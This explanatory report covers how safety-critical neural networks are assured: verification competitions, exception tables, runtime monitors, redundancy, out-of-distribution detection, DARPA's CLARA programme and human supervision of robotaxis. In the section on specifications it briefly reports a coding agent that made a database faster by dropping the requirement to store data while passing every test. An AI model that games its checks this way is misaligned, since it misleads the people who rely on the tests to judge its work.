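If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Inputs such as 0.3 have no logical meaning, so two more neurons per letter compute ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 0.5), which is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. The clauses have a solution if and only if some input makes all these quantities 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

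The competition includes 100 networks built in a similar way, with up to 100 letters each. Four tools solved all of them within the time limit. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many individual questions are much easier.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in July 2026. The field has grown since the previous year, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives the best result of any tool on some of the question sets:

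| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Questions | Proved | Disproved | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Small photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 39 | 89% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

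The original ACAS Xu verification runs in 2017 took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve every question, typically in a few seconds.

The image results are harder to interpret because the share solved depends on how the questions were chosen. For both sets of small photographs, the questions excluded properties that a simple bounding method could prove, so they were unusually hard. Some of the VGG16 questions, however, let only a single pixel change.

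The traffic sign networks show why test scores should not be relied on. Two of the three had a test accuracy above 95 per cent on German signs, but the tools in the competition proved none of the 45 robustness properties for the three networks and found counterexamples to 36. These networks use weights of only +1 and −1, which may make them unusually fragile or unusually hard for the tools to verify.

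A simplified version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects, is the closest example to the pedestrian brake. The best tool proved 66 of 72 properties. Each property required only that at least one box still identify the same object after small changes to a particular 52-by-52-pixel image.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One benchmark uses networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When the training allowed for changes of 2/255, one network classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove it both correct and robust on 66.0 per cent. When the training allowed for changes of 8/255, a network of the same design classified only 57.2 per cent correctly and could be proved correct and robust on only 35.5 per cent. A pedestrian detector with these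 figures would be useless, although detecting one kind of object may be easier than distinguishing ten.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer. Many of these were invalid counterexamples, which are easy to catch. A false proof is more dangerous, and it is harder to catch because the organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a set of image networks called vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may use a better method, but it gave wrong answers on other questions. The people who set these 200 properties had also removed nearly all those with known counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof.

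### Checking every input

When the inputs form a finite list and someone knows the right answer for each, engineers can check them all without a solver. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center, does this for the simplified horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. After training the networks, the researchers run every entry of the original lookup table through them and compare the advisories. Wherever a network is wrong, they store the correct advisory in a small table of exceptions. In use, the system searches the exceptions first and runs the network only if it finds no match. The combination, called a Safety Net, agrees with the original table at every entry.

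| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Inputs in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Advisories the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Total size | 5 MB | 234 MB |
| Training time on a workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per advisory on its processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

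At these speeds, a processor taking one input at a time could check the whole horizontal system in under a minute and the vertical one in about half an hour. Training takes far longer than checking. The full table serves as both the training data and the test data. This is harmless here because the network only has to memorise a known list and will never receive an input from outside it, but it would normally be a serious error.

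The sweep has an advantage over a solver because it runs the actual code and needs no mathematical model of the network. If engineers run it on the aircraft's own computer, the results include all of that computer's rounding. Correctness also no longer depends on the quality of the network, because a poor network only needs more exceptions, which take up memory.

The guarantee applies to the listed inputs. Real encounters fall between them, so the system rounds each encounter to the nearest entry. In the horizontal system, the listed bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. Earlier table-based versions interpolate between neighbouring entries instead, and may give different advice for the same encounter.

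An earlier version (Damour and colleagues, 2021) covers the gaps by combining the sweep with solvers. It divides the encounters into 304,000 boxes, and a verifier checks whether the network's advisories are consistent with the table throughout each box. Any box the verifier cannot confirm goes into the exceptions. This is closer to a proof for every input, but the study covered only one time to closest approach (zero seconds) and one pair of aircraft speeds.

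The other limit is the number of inputs. The horizontal system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that covering the full range of speeds and distances would raise the number of inputs per network from 53,792 to about 1.2 billion. A computer could still check them all in several hours per network. But if the networks were wrong at the same rate as before, each would need about 4 million exceptions. Storing the exceptions for 40 networks would take more than 2 gigabytes, even in the compact format the researchers propose, and a modern flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory.

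A Safety Net also reproduces any mistakes in the table. The approach requires a table, so it cannot be used for camera input.

### Partial and mistaken properties

A Safety Net must match the table everywhere, whereas a solver's proof covers only the specified property. For example, a network that always recommends a strong left turn would satisfy the head-on property above. Engineers can add more properties, but the ten commonly used for ACAS Xu still do not determine the right advisory in every encounter.

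Some of the ten properties may be wrong. The competition's tools found counterexamples to 47 of the 186 ACAS Xu questions, but Boniol and colleagues had already found that a version of the lookup table itself violates four of the properties. An engineer therefore has to examine the encounter to find out whether a counterexample comes from a training error, a fault in the table, or a property that good advice should sometimes violate.

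Most of these properties also concern a single decision, while a collision results from a sequence of them. Engineers can extend the proof by building the vehicle's motion into the network under test, as the competition's cersyve set of control problems does. Its properties require a system that starts in a safe state to remain in one, for every possible state within stated limits. Three tools solved all 12 questions and found six of the properties false. The networks had at most six inputs and 4,000 weights, so such proofs are feasible for an autopilot's control loop but still far from feasible for a network that processes camera images.

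### Real numbers and computer numbers

Many verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after each step, so the order of additions can change a result. If a verifier adds in one order and the car's processor in another, the processor can produce a number outside the range the verifier proved. Researchers at the car parts supplier Continental (2026) have built a verifier whose bounds allow for these differences in order.

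The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. Organisers used to accept counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. A counterexample now has to violate the property exactly, on a fixed version of the software, to overturn another tool's proof.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems*, gave widely used verifiers questions whose answers they had worked out in advance, and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) takes a more direct approach by checking a network's C code instead of its formula. Its test problems have been part of the main software verification competition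 since the 2026 edition.

Engineers can often deal with rounding by proving slightly more than they need. If the deployed scores never differ from the exact ones by more than ε, two scores proved to be more than 2ε apart in exact arithmetic will keep the same order on the aircraft. Engineers still have to show that the bound ε holds for every input, and the margin does not help where ACAS Xu's scores are nearly tied.

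### Images near known images

A robustness proof covers a small neighbourhood around one image. In one set of questions about indoor robots, the camera may move by as little as 0.01 millimetres. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 questions in this set, which is an impressive computational result. But a car at 20 metres per second travels 0.01 millimetres in half a microsecond, so its next camera frame is far outside the neighbourhood, and the proof is of little use to a driver.

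Proving robustness to changes of one brightness step per pixel around every training image would cover almost no new photographs, because they almost always differ from the old ones by more than that. Allowing larger changes would cover more photographs but make the proof harder, and at some size the robustness property becomes false because the changes could erase the pedestrian.

A more promising idea is to describe images by how they are generated. In one part of the competition, a first network draws a road scene from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the scene. The verifier treats the pair as a single network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance throughout a range of scenes. The scenes' pixels may differ greatly, and nobody has to specify which pixels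 make a vehicle. The best tools settled 20 of 21 such properties, proving eight and disproving 12.

The drawing network replaces the missing specification, and it was also fitted to data. If it never draws a vehicle in thick fog, the proof does not cover thick fog. It may also draw vehicles that look wrong in ways the second network has learned to accept. Developers would have to show that the drawing network's pictures include everything the camera will record, which is the same coverage problem.

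### Does cheaper proof help?

Proofs about conventional software used to be rare because experts had to write them by hand, which *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes as a bigger obstacle than any gap in the theory. AI models are now taking over much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

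Costs are still falling. *RAIN* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes proofs for the proof checker Rocq. The agent proved over 90 per cent of the theorems it attempted in a software collection published after the agent's underlying model was released. On another set of theorems, it cost 48.8 per cent less than the coding agent Claude Code and 17.3 per cent less than OpenAI's Codex, with comparable success.

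AI has also made verifiers for networks easier to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created one called Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code. It came second in the competition, solving 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track with no incorrect answers. This is good evidence that AI can write a competitive verifier, but each proof still takes computing time. Proofs about hand-written code often require an insight into why the code works, and AI models can now supply many of these. There are few such insights to find in a trained network, so a verifier mostly has to work through cases, and the worst cases remain hard even if AI wrote the verifier.

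As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove makes up more of the remaining work. *EconCSLib* (2026) collects 24 research papers in economics and computation that AI has helped translate, in whole or in part, into the language of the proof checker Lean. Lean has checked all 986,391 lines, but people have yet to confirm that the formal statements match the papers. The project describes this human check as the labor-intensive part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells such expertise, but the other evidence supports their view.

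Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, gives examples of a good and a bad specification. A coding agent made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the result passed every test. By contrast, a data compression program written in Lean has a very clear requirement:

decompress(compress(d)) = d, for all data d

One line captures the essential purpose of the program, so a proof of it is worth a great deal.

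Some parts of a learned component have requirements this clear. AI-written proofs could show that the code on an aircraft's computer calculates the function in the model description, or that a Safety Net looks up its exceptions correctly. Such proofs would make the second V of the W-shaped process cheaper and more reliable. For the pedestrian brake, a proof could show that the car sends the braking command whenever the network reports a pedestrian and the time to collision is below four seconds.

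None of these proofs would show that the network reports the pedestrians who are there. An AI model could generate further properties, such as that a box should not disappear when the image gets slightly darker, and a verifier might prove some of them. But someone would still have to judge whether the properties together are enough to ensure that the network recognises pedestrians, and nobody has found a set that is.

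## Can the surrounding system make up for an incomplete component?

Engineers can make a car safer than its pedestrian detector alone would allow by adding parts that catch the detector's mistakes. This works well when a simple device can recognise the danger and take a safe action, but much less well when recognising the danger is the task that required a neural network.

### Trusting the guard instead of the network

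In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the reasons people trust critical software. Suppose a program has run for n hours without failure. With no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10n hours without failure. But an assessor who has studied the design and is 95 per cent confident that the program has no faults can put the chance at 95 per cent or more, because software without faults does not fail.

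Nobody understands the inside of a large network well enough to make such a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust the network as little as possible and rely on simpler, well-understood parts that guard it. They call this the dependability perspective. Under the alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to make the network itself reliable through careful training, testing and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby expect most real systems to need some of both.

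A runtime monitor, or guard, has an easier task than a verifier, which must show that a property holds for every input. The monitor checks the property only in the system's current situation, so developers don't have to list the possible situations beforehand. A situation they never imagined can be harmless if the monitor detects the danger in time.

### A monitor with a safe fallback

The clearest case is a small drone that has to stay inside a permitted area. Suppose a network flies the drone at 20 metres per second. A conventional monitor uses the drone's position from the navigation system to calculate its distance to the boundary. If the drone can slow by 4 metres per second every second, it needs 50 metres to stop. Half a second of delay adds 10 metres, and an allowance for position error adds 5. The monitor therefore takes control and begins stopping the drone when the boundary is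 65 metres ahead.

The monitor that keeps the drone inside its area consists of little more than a subtraction and a comparison, so engineers can trace, review and test it like any other flight software. It would keep the drone inside the area even if the network had random weights, although the drone would then do little useful work. F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses this kind of arrangement.

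Designers can sometimes change the job so that a simple guard is possible. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated perception on a public road but not on its own isolated track.

The drone's monitor also relies on having a safe fallback. Stopping is reasonable for a train or a hovering drone, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air. ACAS Xu has no harmless default either, because "clear of conflict" can lead to a collision just as a wrong turn can. A monitor that rejects the network's advisory therefore needs a better one from another source, such as the stored exceptions in a Safety Net. Even shutting down can be difficult in a nuclear plant, where it may require both automatic steps and expert operators, depending on the state of the plant.

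For the pedestrian brake, the fallback is the driver, who can still brake when the system rejects an unusual image.

### When the monitor has to recognise things

Bloomfield and Rushby divide an autonomous system into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses that model to decide what to do. Conventional software can guard the actions, for example by calculating from speeds and distances whether a planned lane change leaves enough room. But if the perception network has missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from the model that the guard uses, and the guard will let the car drive on. Several published safety checkers for self-driving cars have this weakness, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

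The guard could instead have its own radar and brake for anything solid in the car's path. It would not need to recognise pedestrians. However, its responses would be crude. It would brake hard for a cardboard box even if the main system had correctly identified the box and planned to drive over it. The main system would also have to avoid safe manoeuvres that might trigger the guard.

Such a guard also covers only some kinds of car crash. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a US study that sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

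They also give the opposite view, which resembles Chambers's experience with chemical reactors. Accidents have countless causes, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, so the guard may not need to know the cause. This is a fair point about the response, but the guard still has to detect the danger, and a forward-facing radar will not detect a car coming from the side.

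Adding more sensors does not guarantee that the system will use them well. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched back and forth between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and never established where she was heading. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 112 metres in 5.6 seconds, more than three times the 35 metres it needed to stop in the earlier example.

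The fault was in how the software combined the sensors' data, a step needed only because there are several sensors. Uber's method was particularly poor and developers now use better ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby write that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

### Multiplying failure rates

Adding a monitor seems to make very low failure rates easy to reach. Suppose a component fails once in 10,000 demands, and a monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures. If the two fail independently, the system fails once in 10 million demands:

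10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

Now suppose there is a share b of the component's failures that the monitor can never detect, perhaps because both use the same camera and neither can make out a dark coat at night. If p is the component's failure rate and m is the monitor's miss rate on the remaining failures, the system's failure rate is

p × (b + (1 − b) × m)

| Share of failures the monitor cannot detect | System failure rate |
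|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 5 million |
| 1% | 1 in 910,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 99,000 |

If the monitor cannot detect a tenth of the component's failures, the system fails about a hundred times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. Improving the monitor's detection of the other failures hardly helps. Even if it missed only 1 in a million of them, the system would still fail about once in 100,000 demands.

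Developers therefore need to measure the size of the blind spot, which takes a lot of testing. By the 3/n bound, showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 failures takes about 3,000 failures, all of them caught. A component that fails once in 10,000 demands needs about 30 million demands to produce that many. If the system got through 30 million demands without failing, that alone would show a system failure rate below 1 in 10 million, so multiplying the component's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate saves no testing.

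Engineers can save time by creating failures artificially, for example by deleting pedestrians from the network's output in a simulator and counting how many of the deletions the monitor catches. This can give them modest confidence in the monitor, but a blind spot shared by the network and the monitor is likely to involve conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

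Butler and Finelli rejected N-version programming, in which several versions of a program vote. The idea dates from 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

The voting rule affects false alarms as well as misses. Suppose each channel of a brake misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and brakes for nothing on 1 occasion in 1,000. If the channels fail independently:

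| The car brakes when | Missed pedestrians | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| Its only channel detects someone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two channels does | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Both of two channels do | 2 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| At least two of three channels do | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in a million |

With two channels, the designer has to choose which kind of error to reduce. Three channels reduce both, if the errors are independent.

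Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers working independently wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran a million tests on each. The engineer Jack Ganssle points out that many versions failed on the same inputs, often in exactly the same way. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independence did not hold "for the particular problem" they had set. One experiment on one program cannot establish how strongly failures coincide elsewhere, but anyone who multiplies the failure probabilities of separate versions has since had to justify assuming independence.

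Voting still helps when the channels share a weakness. In the brake example, suppose 1 pedestrian in 500 is so hard to see that all three channels miss them, while each channel still misses 1 in 100 overall. The vote then misses about 2.2 in 1,000, which is about seven times the rate in the table but less than a quarter of the rate for a single channel. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise say there is little doubt that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but engineers lack a way to show how much a particular system gains.

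Networks trained on the same images are likely to share mistakes, and even separately collected datasets may omit the same rare event. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged them for several metres. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included a person thrown under the wheels.

Language models have revived interest in N-version programming because they make extra versions of a program easy to produce. The original objection still applies, since there is little reason to expect versions to contain different mistakes if they were written by the same model or by models trained on much the same code.

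### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor, called an out-of-distribution detector, checks whether the input resembles the training data, rather than checking the network's answer. It typically calculates a score for how unusual the input is and triggers the fallback when the score passes a threshold.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic sign reader to separate the situations that such a detector would ideally catch:

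- A car built for Europe meets a Chinese sign, which is outside its operational design domain.
- It meets a European sign so rare that the training data contain only a few examples.
- It meets a sign that the data do cover but that the network failed to learn, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

A range check can catch a speed or distance outside ACAS Xu's limits, but it can't catch any of these signs, because their pixel values are all ordinary. The unlearned sign is the hardest to catch by comparing inputs with the training data, because it resembles images in that data.

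*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes significant overlap between the scores that simple detection methods give to familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so any threshold lets some unfamiliar inputs through and rejects some familiar ones. Valentin also raises the case of a new combination of familiar features. If the training images include foggy days and clear nights but no foggy nights, it is unclear whether the detector should reject a foggy night on which the network performs well.

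Christensen and colleagues' method for deriving a domain from recorded data could also serve as a monitor. Going by their 2026 results, it would catch more than 95 per cent of points from an excluded region, but in other tests it would have rejected about half of the valid points. Those tests involved only a few numeric inputs, and camera images are much harder to handle.

Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would be far too high for a camera, because at ten frames per second it would produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If 1 image in 100,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95 per cent of those, only about one alarm in a thousand will be genuine. To keep false alarms to one in 10,000 hours of driving, the detector could wrongly reject no more than one frame in 360 million. Designers can require an alarm to persist for several frames, but a strange reflection may persist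 too, and waiting uses up time that the fallback needs.

The right response to an alarm is also often unclear. An unfamiliar image may show a pedestrian in an unusual costume or an empty road in unusual light. Slowing down is sensible in both cases, but full braking is sensible only in the first.

### A ladder of protection

Bloomfield and Rushby's most practical suggestion comes from nuclear power, where engineers use several layers of protection. An operational system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant strays towards a limit, a second system brings it back while it keeps running. If that fails, a third system starts a shutdown. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target, so engineers give it the most rigorous assurance. The second system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

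A self-driving car could have a similar series of fallbacks. One learned system would drive, a second with different sensors or software would watch for danger, and a conventional emergency brake would act last. The second system might detect the cardboard box as an unidentified object and change lanes before the emergency brake has to act.

Suppose the driving system heads for a collision once every 10,000 kilometres and the second system prevents 99 per cent of these. The emergency brake then has to act once every million kilometres. If the two systems miss some of the same hazards, and the second therefore prevents only 90 per cent, the brake has to act ten times as often. A cautious designer can allow for this by giving the second system no credit in the safety calculation and requiring the brake to be good enough on its own. If the two systems then turn out to be less independent than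 assumed, passengers experience more abrupt stops, but this does not invalidate the safety claim.

The last step of the ladder is the difficult one for cars. Nuclear engineers can assure their shutdown system, but no conventional brake covers every kind of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple guards, each designed for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic. On a motorway, the car could use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and reduce its speed. Another device would have to recognise the current conditions and select the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this may be simple enough to do without machine learning, but they do not demonstrate it.

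Monitors can also collect evidence. If an assurance case includes the claim that the car stays at least one metre from pedestrians, a monitor can count how often it comes closer. Many violations by one car may mean a dirty sensor, while many across the fleet suggest an error in the design or in the assurance case. Engineers call such measures safety performance indicators. They can reveal an unforeseen situation, which no list of conditions covers, before it injures anyone.

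### DARPA's CLARA programme

Guards leave the network as it is, but other researchers want to build logical reasoning into the learned component so that each of its conclusions comes with a proof. Carchidi also favours hybrids of learning and logic. In February 2026, DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for CLARA, a programme of this kind. The programme page, *CLARA* (2026), describes the common practice of "tacking" separate reasoning tools onto a learned model as limited in important ways for providing safeguards.

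*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, by the programme's manager, Grosof (2026), lists what DARPA will measure. A system must automatically prove its answers in a form that people can follow. Its error rate must be no higher than that of the best existing system for the task, and its computing time must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of its input.

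DARPA will judge the proofs partly on soundness and completeness. A reasoner is sound if it proves only statements that follow from its rules and facts, and complete if it can prove all of them. A reasoner can be complete in this sense even if nobody has written a rule for a pedestrian in a wheelchair.

The limit on computing time is hard to meet because a probabilistic model needs about 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, or more than 10¹⁸⁰, to describe every dependence among 600 yes-or-no statements. If the statements fall into 60 groups of ten that do not affect each other, 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 numbers are enough. This saving depends on the groups being independent, and a similar assumption failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment. When a potential applicant asked what happens if the structure of the dependences is unknown or changes with the data, DARPA replied in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI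 Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that learning the structure is one of the programme's technical challenges and need not make the calculation intractable again.

### How DeepProbLog works

Grosof's example of such a design is DeepProbLog, which combines neural networks with rules that handle probabilities. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, place it among the neurosymbolic systems in which a network turns images into symbols, logic reasons over the symbols, and both parts learn together. A standard exercise is to add two handwritten digits when the training labels give only the sum:

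1. The network receives each image and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. Suppose it gives the first image a 90 per cent chance of being a 3 and 10 per cent of being an 8. It gives the second an 80 per cent chance of being a 5 and 20 per cent of being a 6.
2. A rule written by a person states that the answer is a + b if the first digit is a and the second is b.
3. The program finds every pair of digits that could produce a given answer and adds up their probabilities. Here only 3 + 5 gives 8, so the probability of 8 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The answers 9, 13 and 14 get 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02.
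4. If the label says 8, the loss is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. The training program calculates how each weight in the network affected this loss, working back through the rule, and adjusts the weights. The network becomes more likely to read the first image as 3 and the second as 5.

Nobody had to label the individual digits, because the rule of addition supplied the missing information. The system can also justify its answer: the first digit is 3, the second is 5, and 3 + 5 = 8.

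### Who supplies the symbols?

The rule covers all 100 pairs of digits and never gives two answers for the same pair, so it is complete and consistent. But if the network reads a badly written 3 as an 8 and the other digit is 5, the system will prove that the sum is 13. Every step of the proof will be correct except the first, which came from the network. Likewise, a car's software could prove from a false output of "no pedestrian ahead" that the car need not brake.

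Training a network on correct final answers does not guarantee that it identifies the correct symbols either. Suppose every training pair contained one 3 and one 5. A network that read every 3 as 5 and every 5 as 3 would get every training sum right, but given two 3s, it would answer 10 instead of 6.

Probabilities reduce the problem, but only if they are accurate. Grosof mentions a rule against striking a target too close to a school bus. One questioner pointed out that guaranteeing such a rule requires the network's probabilities to be well calibrated, meaning that things it rates at 90 per cent are true 90 per cent of the time. DARPA answered that systems should also provide information about the probabilities, such as upper and lower bounds. A car could then slow down whenever the upper bound on "pedestrian ahead" exceeded a few per cent. This is sensible, but someone still has to show,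 using representative test data, that the bounds are right for a pedestrian in a dark coat at night.

The rules may also have gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that the rules in 1980s expert systems seemed reasonable individually but could be inconsistent or incomplete together. DARPA has told applicants not to assume that people will supply the rules, because a system may have to learn them from data. A learned rule can be easier to read than a million weights, but it can also omit whatever is missing from the data.

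Proponents reply that logic does more when it is inside the component than when it only checks the output. DARPA wants reasoning to be part of both training and use, so that rules influence which symbols the network learns, as the addition rule does in DeepProbLog. Grosof also expects people to be able to edit the rules and trace an error to a particular line. If a proof relied on "no pedestrian ahead" and that was false, an investigator could at least identify it as the false statement.

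Rules about the world could also correct some perception errors. A rule that objects continue to exist when their label changes might have helped Uber's software keep track of the woman with the bicycle. It would not help with a pedestrian whom no sensor had detected. DARPA says only that applicants' techniques "could" address the link between a network's outputs and the symbols, which researchers call grounding.

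Bloomfield and Rushby think learning and logic have complementary strengths, but that combining them does not remove the assurance problems of either. CLARA's approach is also in tension with theirs, because building logic into the network can improve what it learns but prevents engineers from assessing the logic as a separate, simple part. Renkhoff and colleagues describe an intermediate design called a safety shield, which uses a logical specification to replace a network's unsafe actions or limit the actions it can choose from. Engineers can verify the shield separately, as they would any guard, but it also needs a correct description of the surroundings.

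There is little evidence yet on whether CLARA's approach works for perception. Grosof worked on a 2015 pilot that used rules to check compliance with Regulation W, a US banking regulation, and reports that it was about 1,000 times faster than the existing, essentially manual process and had about a hundredth of the false alarms. The pilot had no neural network to turn images into symbols, so it does not test the objection.

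CLARA's results will take longer. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports awards of up to $2 million per project and a first phase of 15 months. DARPA (2026) planned to start on 22 June 2026, so that phase would end in September 2027. Applicants choose their own test problems, so a strong result on supply chains or medical guidance might still provide little evidence about cameras.

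## What has to be shown before human supervision is removed?

Guards and fallbacks can do some of a human supervisor's work, but the supervisor also handles situations nobody thought to specify. Before removing the supervisor, developers have to show in the assurance case that the system will handle those situations acceptably on its own.

### What a supervisor contributes

*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) divides the reasoning in tasks such as driving into four levels, in order of increasing uncertainty. Keeping a car between clear lane markings is a skill. Stopping at a stop sign means following a rule. Recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves takes knowledge, because the driver must fill in the missing part from experience. A junction with several contradictory signs requires expertise, because no rule settles what to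 do.

Automation handles the first level well if its sensors are reliable. Cummings argued that machine learning could not handle the upper levels because it lacked "top-down" reasoning, in which people use expectations to interpret incomplete information. In one example, a lorry driver reversed slowly to get more room and expected the driverless shuttle behind to back up too. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not drive in reverse, and the two collided. Engineers could easily have written a rule for reversing lorries, but only if they had anticipated the situation.

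### How well people supervise

People can only use this judgement if they are paying attention. Cummings cites fatal crashes of Teslas on Autopilot and of Uber's test car, each with a person who was supposed to be supervising. Cummings attributes the deaths to inattentive drivers who did not realise that the car still needed them.

The driver also has little time to intervene. The pedestrian brake described earlier acts when a collision is less than four seconds away. At 70 km/h, its top permitted speed, the car is then 78 metres from a person standing in the road. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 24 metres to stop. A driver who looks up at that moment has about 2.8 seconds to see the pedestrian, realise that the car is not braking, and press the pedal. A driver who takes 3 seconds hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h, and one who takes 3.5 seconds, at 54 km/h.

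The effect of removing the driver depends on how many failures the driver was catching. Suppose an automatic brake sometimes misses pedestrians. If the driver avoids 9 out of 10 of the resulting collisions, removing the driver makes collisions ten times as frequent. If the driver is usually looking at a phone and avoids only 1 in 10, removing the driver increases collisions by about 11 per cent. Developers therefore need to measure how many failures their supervisors catch.

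A clean crash record from supervised driving is weak evidence that the car is safe on its own, since the supervisor may have prevented crashes. The supervisor's interventions are better evidence, because developers can replay each situation in a simulator without the supervisor and see what the car would have done.

### Remote staff and the San Francisco power cut

Robotaxi companies have kept some human supervision by moving it out of the car. When a Waymo car's software has low confidence about a situation, it can send a question to the company's staff. This supervision is only partial, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not send a question about it. A small staff can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times.

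During the San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars needed help at once. A fire at a substation had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Fortune (2025), some of the cars stopped before junctions and others in the middle, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage, but the requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike", and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting in already congested streets. The company had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco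 Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), a reprinted Reuters report, adds that service resumed a day later.

A system that works on normal days can still fail like this. Suppose 1,000 cars share staff who can answer 100 questions a minute. Normally each car asks one question an hour, so the staff receive about 17 a minute and answer each one immediately. In a power cut, each car has a question after every five minutes of driving. The staff can now answer each car only once every ten minutes, so the average car spends half its time waiting at a junction.

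Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if they handle each car separately.

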